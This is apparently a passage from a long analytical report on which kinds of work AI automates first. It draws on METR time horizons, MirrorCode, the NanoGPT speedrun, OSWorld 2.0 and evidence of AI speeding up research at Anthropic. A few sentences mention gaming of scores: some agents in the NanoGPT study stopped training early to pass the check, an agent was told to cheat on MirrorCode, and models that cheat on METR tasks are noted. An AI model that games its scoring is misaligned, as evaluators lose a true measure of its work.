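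Each task in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The 25 target programs include compression tools, language interpreters and software for biologists. The AI gets the documentation and some example tests. It can run the original program on any input and see the output, but it can't see the source code or use the internet. It can therefore answer almost any question about what the new program should do by running the original.

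Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and the new version must produce exactly the same output on all of them. Epoch AI withholds 34% of the tests on average, because otherwise an AI could store the right answers in a table and look them up. Scoring happens on a separate system that doesn't contain the original program, so the AI can't pass by secretly calling it. Epoch AI also told an agent to cheat if it could, and the agent failed to do so.

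The clearest result is for gotree, a set of more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best AI versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests, failing on an obscure command for editing dates. This counts as a failure under the strict rule, though Epoch AI reasonably calls the result nearly perfect.

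Models could not yet build larger programs when the benchmark launched. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Opus 4.7 led with a score of 56% and that every model failed on the most complex tasks. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Budgets this large matter for the comparison because many older benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 for tasks that would take a person weeks.

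The human times are estimates, and the models had probably seen the original source code in training, since most of the programs are public. Epoch AI looked for signs that the models had memorized the code. The models rebuilt several programs without such signs and failed on some that had them, so memorization can't explain all the successes, though it may have raised the scores.

### Research mathematics

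A proof can take a mathematician years to find, but the statement to be proved is exact, and a finished proof is usually much easier to check than to find. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. A task in mathematics can therefore be very long and still have a clear goal and, in the best case, a result that is easy to check.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduced the model of that name in September 2026, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's set of mathematics problems. OpenAI also says the model helped solve long-standing open problems. The score shows skill at very hard problems with known answers, which differs from working on open questions. It is also unclear from "helped" how much of the work mathematicians did, and both claims come from the company that sells the model.

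If AI did most of the work on these problems, Greenblatt's second dimension needs some adjustment. Long-standing open problems usually need new ideas, and he expects AI to be weak at producing them. Perhaps easy checking makes it practical to try many ideas and discard the bad ones. Or developers may have trained their models so heavily on mathematics that they produce better ideas there than in other fields. In either case, ease of checking would matter even more than he claims.

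### The forecast for the end of 2026

Greenblatt's forecast of years to decades is hard to test with the results available by December 2026. Press reports gave a figure of one working week for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. If that figure is right, multiplying it by his factor of 20 gives 800 hours, or about five months of work. Two years would need a factor of 100, which he called plausible in the spring, and ten years would need a factor of 500. These estimates are rough because METR's new tasks are more open-ended than the ones he was comparing with, and that alone could widen the gap.

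MirrorCode can't settle the question either. Epoch AI believes MirrorCode's hardest programs would take an engineer months, so even a perfect score would not demonstrate a horizon of years. The launch scores count somewhat against the forecast, because models were still failing on those programs in June. But MirrorCode requires every test to pass, and more capable models, including GPT-6 Astra, came out afterwards.

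The weaker claim behind the forecast has held up better. Models whose time horizons METR measured in hours have rebuilt programs that would probably take people weeks, so software that is easy to check seems to become automatable well before other work of the same length.

### Do these tasks just split into small pieces?

A commenter on Greenblatt's post offered a different explanation. He suggested asking how long each person would need to stay on a project if an unlimited supply of people could take turns. Someone who joins a MirrorCode project for a few days can pick one failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, fix that part, check that nothing else has broken, and hand over to the next person. The job might take a year of labour, but nobody needs to stay on it for more than a few days.

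The same reasoning applies to searching software for security flaws, because different people can search different parts of the code and then follow up the most promising leads. The commenter thought the true horizon on Greenblatt's tasks might be a few days or a week. He expected a large team whose members each knew little about the project to write messy code and make many mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover. The programs that AI rebuilt seemed to him to have roughly these faults.

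The order of automation depends partly on why these tasks are easy for AI. If they are easy because the results can be checked, AI should also do well on a long, checkable task that can't be split into parts. AI should do badly on that task if splitting is the reason, and Newman's argument that a project is more than a bundle of tasks would still hold. Newman's engineers had to discover what their product should be, whereas someone rebuilding gotree can find the answer in the original program.

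Greenblatt broadly agreed and accepted that the horizon might be only a few days on the commenter's definition, but he replied that a short horizon of this kind could have large effects. He thinks an AI might greatly speed up AI research if it could match a team whose members each leave after a week, even when that team can use up to 100 times the normal amount of labour. He thinks a one-week horizon on METR's definition would mean much less. AIs may also become better than people at working this way, since they can absorb many written notes very quickly.

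The commenter accepted that point too. He thought splitting these particular tasks might not waste much labour, so AI could have large effects even with short horizons. But he expected people to stay closely involved for longer, because AI would still learn little on the job and would speed up some kinds of work much more than others.

MirrorCode only helps a little in choosing between the two explanations. Epoch AI points out that an AI without the source code has to design the whole program's structure and can't translate the code line by line. But the tests compare only outputs, so a badly organized program can still pass. Nearly all the impressive successes are on tasks that are both easy to check and easy to split, so it is impossible to say how much each property contributes.

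### A clear metric with weak results

If easy checking were enough, AI agents should do well at any task with a clear score. METR (2026) tested this in July on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes, in 82 successive records.

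METR compared the improvements that agents and people achieve on the same budget. Agents often make quick gains on a small budget and then stall, while people keep finding improvements. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the two have achieved the same improvement. Agents are better value than people only below that budget.

Two leading contributors told METR how long six of their records had taken. METR combined their answers with an AI model's estimates for the other records and concluded that each 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR warns that this figure is very uncertain, partly because it leaves out the time contributors spent talking and thinking between records.

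Six models then tried to improve on the record from March 2026, which took 85.56 seconds. Each had up to $10,000 and five days, with 32 graphics processors for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the programs. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best of them, Opus 4.8, achieved a real speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR compares this with one or two typical human contributions.

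The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The speed-ups themselves don't depend on this assumption, and they are small. Contributors had cut the training time by 57% since January 2025. METR values all the human work on the contest since 2024 at about $250,000, so even an expenditure horizon of $3,300 is a little over 1% of that total.

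The score was part of the trouble, because it is harder to check than it looks. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent has to repeat each test several times or it can mistake luck for progress. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most attempts. The score can also reward the wrong thing. Some agents stopped training as soon as the model first reached the target, which worked in the test, but the contest's maintainer would reject this trick as too fragile. He considered about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept. He called one of GPT-5.5's changes, a faster way of loading data, the "coolest one", but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

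A shortage of ideas seems to have been the larger obstacle. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them new combinations of the same few settings. The human contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Once they had a good idea, carrying it out was usually quick. METR estimates that an invented improvement took about eight times as much human effort per 1% gain as one borrowed from elsewhere. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, a second $10,000 won't help much once it has found those.

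NanoGPT therefore counts against the simple claim that easy checking is enough, but it fits Greenblatt's two-part version. His own AI research trial had much the same result. At METR's wage, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work, which can stand beside the other results, though METR calls the conversion awkward because so much of the money went on experiments:

| Task, each with a fairly cheap check | Need for new ideas | Human work the AI matched |
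|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's two software projects | Low | 3 to 12 months |
| Rebuilding gotree | Low | 2 to 17 weeks |
| Greenblatt's AI research task | High | A few days to just over a week |
| NanoGPT speedrun | High | About 22 hours |

The study covers one contest and only agents working alone. The starting record already included some improvements that AI had found, which left fewer easy ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Newer models might do considerably better, since the gains from the study's more recent models were still growing slowly as those models spent more.

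Greenblatt thinks that only a small part of current AI research is both easy to check and needs few new ideas. That part includes writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact description, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a good benchmark. It excludes changes to the largest training runs, because checking whether they work requires an expensive experiment. He therefore expected AI that excelled only at checkable software to give AI research a moderate boost before other work limited further progress.

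Greenblatt may have underestimated the boost from AI as a whole. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), by the blogger thezvi, reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that a METR investigation at Anthropic found a factor of about 2. Either more of the research is easy to check than he thought, or AI has become more useful on the parts that are hard to check.

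## The case that no single order exists

Greenblatt still ranks tasks on a few simple scales, but other researchers doubt that any short list of properties can predict the order in which tasks become automatable. They think how hard a task is for AI depends on the domain, how much the task relies on seeing and moving, and what developers trained the model to do. If they are right, a ranking by length or vagueness would misplace many tasks.

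The best-known version of this doubt is Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts well or pass an intelligence test, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have perceived and moved for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that people don't notice how much work they involve. Abstract reasoning is recent and takes people effort, so they overestimate how hard it is for a machine.

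If Moravec was right, how long a task takes a human is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI whenever the task depends on perception or movement. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. GPT-5, from about the same time, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on software tasks. METR mentions the coffee figure only in passing, in a list of caveats, so it deserves little weight as a measurement.

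### Short tasks that stayed with people

By spring 2025, METR had found that the best models succeeded at about half of software tasks that take people an hour. In the essay *Where's my ten-minute AGI?*, Epoch AI asked why people were still writing their own e-mails, most of which take much less than an hour. Some people might be underusing AI, but the essay focuses on the limits of the systems themselves.

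Its author went through a year's e-mails to see what had stopped an AI from handling them. One was about a chat to discuss a possible job. An AI could have written a polite reply in seconds, but it had no information on whether the recipient wanted the job or when he was free. Another followed up on a conversation that no AI had access to. Giving an AI access to a calendar is easy, but recording everyone's conversations for it to use is much harder because of privacy, security and social norms.

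These examples show that a task that takes a few minutes can stay unautomated for years, but they are weaker evidence about what is hard for AI. A newly hired assistant would have failed at the same e-mails for the same reason. Someone who expects vague tasks to come last could also say that these e-mails are underspecified and so belong late in the order.

The essay also cites poor reliability as an obstacle to automation. Extrapolating from the drop between the 50% and 80% horizons, it estimates that the horizon at 99% success is under one minute, but METR has too few tasks to test that figure. In any case, a stricter standard shortens the horizon on every kind of work, so it can explain why little has been automated but explains little about the order.

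The essay's strongest argument is that the horizon depends on which tasks the researchers pick. Tamay Besiroglu repeated METR's exercise with chess and found that AI systems of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, and that modern chess programs would have horizons of decades. These numbers are speculative because he had to guess how playing strength relates to human thinking time, but nobody would have forecast office automation from them. Some researchers of the time regarded chess as a good route to general intelligence, and the essay suggests that today's focus on self-contained software tasks could be a similar mistake.

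Another of its examples is less convincing. AI can quickly find information in texts that would take a person days to read, which looks like a very long horizon. But METR doesn't count such a search as a long task, since many people could each search one part of the text.

### How far apart the domains are

In 2025 METR applied its method to other domains. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use, where a model looks at a screen and operates programs with a mouse and keyboard, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. METR found similar exponential trends across domains, but at different levels, and expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

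The comparison relied on existing benchmarks with some data on human performance. Epoch AI's essay gives enough figures for a rough reconstruction. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people took a median of 112 seconds, and the leading system, UI-TARS-1.5, succeeded on 42.5% of the tasks. The reconstruction assumes that every task takes the median time and that the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 per doubling of human time, as in the invented example near the start of this report. The tasks are then about half a doubling longer than the system's horizon, which works out to 79 seconds. The best software horizon at the time was about an hour and a half, nearly 70 times longer.

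Weak visual perception may be only part of the explanation. In an early version of METR's comparison, self-driving and video understanding had roughly the same time horizon as software, even though both depend heavily on perception. The full study covered nine domains and updated the conclusions, so this result is only suggestive.

Epoch AI expected scores on OSWorld to pass 85% by the end of 2025. Leading general models seem to have reached that level about half a year late. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% in June 2026 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent at 90.2% in August. Epoch AI reviewed the benchmark and found that its makers keep changing the instructions, so scores from different dates are hard to compare. Even a near-perfect score proves little, because typical tasks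 are as simple as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet.

A harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the AI must file an expense claim, which requires reading the company's rules, matching receipts to bank records, finding employee details in an old report, and noticing an e-mail that arrives halfway through and changes the claim. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark, also titled *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 5 later completed 44.3%.

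The rough method used above turns these scores into horizons:

| System and benchmark | Median human time | Success rate | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, OSWorld | 112 seconds | 42.5% | 1.3 minutes |
| Opus 4.8, OSWorld-Verified | About 2 minutes | 83.5% | 12 minutes |
| Opus 4.8, *OSWorld 2.0* | 1.6 hours | 20.6% | 20 minutes |
| Opus 5, *OSWorld 2.0* | 1.6 hours | 44.3% | 74 minutes |

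METR estimates Opus 4.6's time horizon on software at about 12 hours, 36 to 60 times the two computer-use figures for Opus 4.8. The true gap is probably wider, since Opus 4.8 is the later model. By these estimates, computer use improved about as fast as software in the year to mid-2026, so the gap did not close.

The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed only 20 to 24% of the shortest tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (under 45 minutes). That is lower than the assumed curve predicts, so the 20-minute figure may be too high.

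The gap may have narrowed since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on *OSWorld 2.0* at about 40 minutes per task. If 72.6% is the share of tasks completed, the same calculation gives a horizon of about five hours. But the score more likely includes partial credit, since Opus 5 gets 77.7% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard when partial credit is counted. A score that includes partial credit can't be converted into a horizon this way.

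*OSWorld 2.0* also shows that computer-use tasks that are short for people can be hard for AI. XLANG Lab sorted the tasks by how long they take people and by the average partial score of five models. Of the tasks that take people over two hours, 76.3% were hard for AI. Of those that take under half an hour, 44.4% were hard and only 11.1% were easy. The short group may contain as few as nine tasks, since those percentages fit four hard tasks, four of medium difficulty and one easy one.

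In one travel-booking task, an advertisement keeps moving around the screen. A person closes it without thinking. The AI takes a screenshot, finds the close button in it and clicks there, but by then the button has moved. Halving the time the task takes a person would not make it easier for the AI. Checking an edited video causes similar trouble, because the AI sees only occasional still images. XLANG Lab concludes that *OSWorld 2.0* only partly supports the time-horizon trend. The AI takes more steps on tasks that take people longer, but its success also depends on what the task requires.

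### Equal length, unequal difficulty

Software tasks don't fall into a neat order either. METR notes that price did not predict success on SWE-Lancer's freelance jobs, which range from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a feature. If price were proportional to hours of work, that range would span more than nine doublings in task length. With the slope used above, a model that succeeded on 95% of the cheapest jobs would succeed on about 7% of the most expensive.

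Price is only a rough stand-in for time. A client may pay more because a job is urgent or because nobody has taken it, and such noise would weaken any correlation. But the complete lack of correlation over so wide a range is surprising.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* gives a possible reason for differences of this kind. WeirdML is a set of 17 unusual machine-learning problems. Its developer couldn't afford to time people on them, so four AI models estimated how long a typical AI researcher, working without AI, would need to reach each of five scores between 25% and 95%. The developer then fitted time horizons with a method like METR's. GPT-5's horizon was clearly shorter for the high scores than for the low ones, even though the fit already accounted for the extra time a person would need to reach a high score.

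The developer suggests that some tasks need a brilliant insight and little code, while others need a lot of routine code and no insight. Both kinds might take a person a week, but AI would have a huge advantage on the second. The human times are guesses. For the three tasks that the developer also estimated, the developer's times were between a third and an eighth of the models' estimates. Adjusting for this widened the gap between high and low scores.

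### A search for the properties that matter

In 2026, an analyst working with METR's resources tried to find out why AI does better on some of METR's tasks than on others of the same length. The analyst put GPT-5.4 inside each task's environment, with the same tools as a model attempting the task, and had it grade the task on about 25 properties, nearly all of them yes-or-no. These included whether a model could check its exact score easily and without limit, whether the task resembled what developers train on, and whether experts could take turns on it without losing much time.

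The analyst compared these grades with how much harder or easier each task was than its length suggests. The analyst measured this with the residual, the difference between a model's actual success rate on a task and the rate its time-horizon curve predicts. For example, if a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds in one of six attempts at a two-hour task, its success rate is 17%, which is 33 percentage points below the predicted 50%. The analyst averaged each task's residuals over four models (Opus 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex from OpenAI), then used three statistical measures to look for links between these averages and the graded properties.

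The analysis found very little. Before running it in full, the analyst had named three properties as the most promising. One was whether a task could be checked reasonably well with little effort and required no new ideas, which is Greenblatt's account without the restriction to software. Another was whether a model could improve its answer in small steps using known methods, or the task was routine enough not to need this. All three effects were small, with wide error bars, and one was in the opposite direction from what the analyst expected.

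The analyst had also picked a longer list of properties in advance. Only one was significant in the expected direction, and only barely, on a single measure. That property was whether a model could solve the task entirely with approaches it already knew. Testing many properties at once calls for a stricter standard of significance, but few would have passed even the usual one.

The analyst still thinks that AI's abilities are very uneven and attributes the result mostly to the data and the method. METR's tasks are nearly all automatically graded software tasks, so they may vary too little in the properties that matter. GPT-5.4 may have graded some of them wrongly, and yes-or-no grades don't capture degree. Errors in the human times directly affect the residuals. A model that cheats scores zero, even on a task it could have solved honestly. Several causes may also overlap so much that no single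 one stands out.

This null result counts against the idea that one easily graded property explains most of the unevenness within METR's suite. The analyst took it as moderate evidence that simple, objective properties can't describe where AI is strong. It has little bearing on Greenblatt's main claim, which compares METR's tasks with large, easily checked projects that the suite barely includes. It also doesn't mean that length explains everything. GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many tasks near its horizon show that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, though the 25 properties didn't explain why.

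The analyst read records of the models' attempts and guesses that two things matter most within software: how closely a task resembles the training data, in both its general approach and its details, and whether the model can improve its answer bit by bit. If the guess about training data is right, the order of automation depends partly on what developers choose to train on, which they can change from one year to the next.

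### What experts expected to come first

Experts have tried to predict the order before. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators asked 352 machine-learning researchers when AI would match people at particular tasks. The median answers can now be compared with events:

| Task | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | About 2022 | Late |
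| Write a high-school history essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | About three years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | About 2050 | Probably decades early |
| Find and prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals | About 2060 | Partly achieved by 2026 |

The researchers expected laundry first and mathematics last. No laundry robot had met that standard by the end of 2022, but language models were writing good school essays by 2023. The evidence on mathematics is less direct, because FrontierMath asks for answers and the Putnam asks for written proofs. Still, GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect FrontierMath score is hard to reconcile with a wait until 2050 for the Putnam. The last task in the table also requires AI to choose its own theorems and work without help, and OpenAI's claim that the model helped with open problems doesn't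 show that it can do this.

Folding a shirt takes a person less than a minute and finding a publishable theorem can take months, yet mathematics came before laundry for AI. That fits Moravec's paradox better than an order based on task length. Ease of checking could explain why mathematics came early, but not why laundry came later, since anyone can see whether a shirt is folded. These are only a few tasks, and I picked ones that make the contrast easy to see, so they can't establish a general rule.

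### A rough tendency with large exceptions

People who expect long tasks to come last can accept most of these exceptions. Long tasks could still be harder for AI on average, even if price, perception and training data reverse the order for many pairs of tasks. Similarly, tall people tend to weigh more than short people, although many short people outweigh many tall ones.

Within METR's suite, the time a task takes people is a fairly good guide overall to its difficulty for AI, even though difficulty changes little between 2 and 30 minutes. This held when Nguyen and Fithian let each task's difficulty differ from what its length implied, and let related tasks share part of that difference. *OSWorld 2.0* shows the same tendency in a domain where AI is much weaker. None of the models compared completed more than 10% of the tasks that take people 137 to 163 minutes, or any of the longer ones.

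Large differences between tasks also need not change a forecast of the trend much. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that tasks of the same length vary so much that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Correcting for this moves forecast dates by no more than about a year, because it lowers all the horizons together. Epoch AI's essay likewise treats the seven-month doubling time as more important than the horizon at any one moment.

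Length is therefore more useful for ranking tasks within a domain than across domains. If both horizons double every four months, a 40- to 100-fold gap means a delay of about two years. AI would then become able to do a half-hour job on a screen at about the same time as a programming task that takes a person 20 to 50 hours.

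## The case that fast progress makes the lag short

If AI automated on-screen office work two years after programming, the delay would make little difference to someone planning a thirty-year career. So even if vague, interconnected work comes last, the order may hardly matter as long as AI keeps improving quickly. The length of the delay depends on the gap between AI's time horizons on the two kinds of work, how fast those horizons double, and whether they double equally fast on both.

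### From a gap in difficulty to a gap in years

Suppose AI's horizon on checkable programming is *G* times as long as its horizon on some vaguer kind of work, and both double every *d* months. The vaguer work then reaches any given horizon later than programming by

$$\text{lag} = d \times \log_2 G$$

The logarithm counts the doublings between the two horizons. The table uses the long-run doubling time of about 7 months and the 3.6 months that the press reported from METR's November 2026 update:

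| Gap | Doublings | Lag in months, doubling every 7 months | Lag in months, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 11.1 | 5.7 |
| 20-fold | 4.3 | 30.3 | 15.6 |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 46.5 | 23.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 69.8 | 35.9 |

An error in the gap matters much less than an error in the doubling time. If the gap is 200-fold instead of 100-fold, the vaguer work arrives one doubling later, but if the doubling time is twice as long, the whole delay is twice as long. A 1,000-fold gap with fast doublings can therefore mean a shorter wait than a 100-fold gap with slow ones.

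The formula works only if the two horizons grow at the same rate. Over 24 months, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 100-fold, and one that doubles every 7 months grows about 11-fold, so the gap between them widens about 9-fold. Suppose programming starts at 40 hours and the vaguer work at 24 minutes, a 100-fold gap. Programming reaches 2,000 hours, a working year, after 20 months. The vaguer work reaches it after 86 months, five and a half years later.

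Forecasters disagree about which of these cases applies. METR found similar exponential trends across domains, which implies a roughly constant lag. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, estimated that horizons on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this gap was not growing rapidly. At 3.6 months per doubling, a gap of that size is a delay of four to six months. Naam thinks horizons on real work are growing more slowly than forecast, so he expects the delay to lengthen. The AI Futures Project gives weight to a third possibility, that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

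### Why doublings might get shorter

*Beyond The Last Horizon*, from the AI Futures Project, makes the main argument for superexponential growth. People who do short tasks well can usually do long ones well too. A poor programmer, for example, writes both short and long programs badly. People manage a long project by splitting it into stages, keeping track of what they have done, and stepping back when a stage goes wrong. These skills work for projects of almost any length, so an AI that acquired them would have little more to learn to work for longer. The group expects an AI to need more new skills to go from a one-second horizon to a one-day horizon than from one year to 100,000 years, although both are increases of roughly 100,000-fold.

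METR's measurements don't show that people are unlimited in this way. The people METR timed had a "time horizon" of about an hour by METR's formal definition, because they tended to give up on problems they couldn't solve. The AI Futures Project attributes this to people having little reason to spend months on an artificial test. That explanation is sensible, but the claim about people still rests on everyday experience.

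An invented example shows what the argument needs. Suppose an AI makes one serious mistake per hour of human working time, at random, and a single unrepaired mistake ruins the task. If it leaves a share *u* of its mistakes unrepaired, its 50% horizon is ln 2 ÷ *u* hours, or about 0.69 ÷ *u*. The table compares two ways in which the AI could get better at repairs:

| Half-years from now | Unrepaired share falls by two points each time | Horizon | Unrepaired share halves each time | Horizon |
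|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 7 hours | 10% | 7 hours |
| 1 | 8% | 9 hours | 5% | 14 hours |
| 2 | 6% | 12 hours | 2.5% | 28 hours |
| 3 | 4% | 17 hours | 1.25% | 55 hours |
| 4 | 2% | 35 hours | 0.6% | 111 hours |
| 5 | 0% | No limit | 0.3% | 222 hours |

An AI's horizon grows superexponentially if the share of its mistakes that it repairs rises toward 100% in equal steps, but only exponentially if each step halves the share it fails to repair. Noticing and repairing mistakes therefore removes the limit on task length only if the AI eventually catches practically all of the mistakes that matter. That is easier to imagine for a program with good tests than for a research plan, where a bad decision may show up years later or never. Superexponential growth could therefore begin on work that is easy to check and reach vaguer work much later.

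### One parameter in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures model, a computer simulation of AI progress, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) this would take. A parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before.

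The effect is easiest to see in a simplified version that uses calendar time. If the next doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *g* times as long as its predecessor, *n* doublings take

$$T = d\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{\,n-1}) = d\,\frac{1-g^n}{1-g}$$

The fraction applies when *g* is not 1; when it is 1, *T* is simply *dn*. When *g* is below 1, the total never exceeds *d* ÷ (1 − *g*), however many doublings are added. With *d* at 3.6 months and *g* at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite within 36 months. The next table starts from a horizon of one working week:

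| *g* | Time to reach 10 working years (9 doublings) | Time to reach 1,200 working years (16 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 32 months | 58 months |
| 1.1 | 49 months | 129 months |

Lifland thought AI might need a horizon of up to 1,200 years on METR's tasks before a superhuman coder existed. He suspected that a very long horizon on a benchmark might correspond to only a few months in real life. The forecast depends more on *g* when the required horizon is longer. This helps explain how changing *g* can move the model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, as Kwa points out in his METR note.

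Shorter doublings also shorten the lag between easy and hard work, but how much depends on why the doublings get shorter. Suppose *g* = 0.9 and the gap stays at 100-fold. If doublings shorten on both kinds of work at the same time, the harder work reaches a one-week horizon 18 months after the easier work, and a ten-year horizon only 7 months after it. If they shorten only as an AI learns to handle longer tasks of that particular kind, the harder work still has to go through the slow doublings that the easier work has already completed, and the delay stays at about 36 months.

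By August 2026 the model's makers no longer trusted horizons alone to set its target. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Their method repeatedly doubles the uplift minus one, so an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5. This avoids guessing a target horizon but requires an accurate measure of how much faster the engineers actually work.

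### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. The best measured model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, so her median implied a doubling every 5.3 months.

After Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February, Cotra, by then at METR, revised her forecast on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, which would require it to double about every 3.3 months. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and it solved four of them reliably.

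The November figure of one working week is well above Cotra's January median and well below her revised guess. It doesn't settle how good either forecast was, because she was forecasting results on software tasks like METR's old ones. She had doubted that METR could make enough such tasks to measure horizons that long.

She gave another reason to expect superexponential growth. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide between people, but a month-long software job is fairly easy to divide, and people nearly always divide one that takes several years. If long projects are mostly collections of tasks that take a few weeks, an AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing others, and the horizon would rise sharply.

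Cotra doubted that this would work completely. Splitting a six-month project so cleanly that workers need no sense of the whole might take two months. She thought the approach could still work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because AIs can write far more plans and records than people have the patience to write. That would shorten the lag for long work that divides easily, but would do much less for projects in which someone has to keep the whole design in mind.

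### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, hard tasks follow easy ones sooner even when *g* is 1. Suppose some kind of vaguely specified work is 24 months behind programming at the current pace. If the pace of research doubles immediately, the wait falls to 12 months. If it doubles only after a year, the wait is 18 months. Each improvement could also help produce the next, so the wait would shrink most for the tasks at the end of the order.

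A measured doubling time already includes any help AI gave during the measurement period, so dividing 3.6 months by the current speed-up would count that help twice. The argument also requires AI to speed up the research that would make it better at vague work, and AI may not do that even if it speeds up research on coding.

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It tracked Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express reports that the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic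 made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

METR's overall judgment also draws on non-public evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a larger role in late 2025.

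Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as they would be without AI. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast. A researcher quoted by 80,000 Hours said colleagues had found promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." Trying many ideas can apparently make up for some lack of judgment about which is best, at least when experiments give answers quickly. People still run the process, and METR heard that AI mostly assists them instead of making major contributions alone.

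Outsiders can't properly check the 80% estimate because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

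Anthropic has since moved towards METR's view. In its August risk report, the company said its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two, the warning threshold in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed that threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic later said it had crossed the threshold, in a filing for its stock-market listing.

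### Objections to the study

The factor of two depends on how one analyses the benchmark scores. Different methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica notes that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models were less closely tuned to the tests. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress look like an acceleration.

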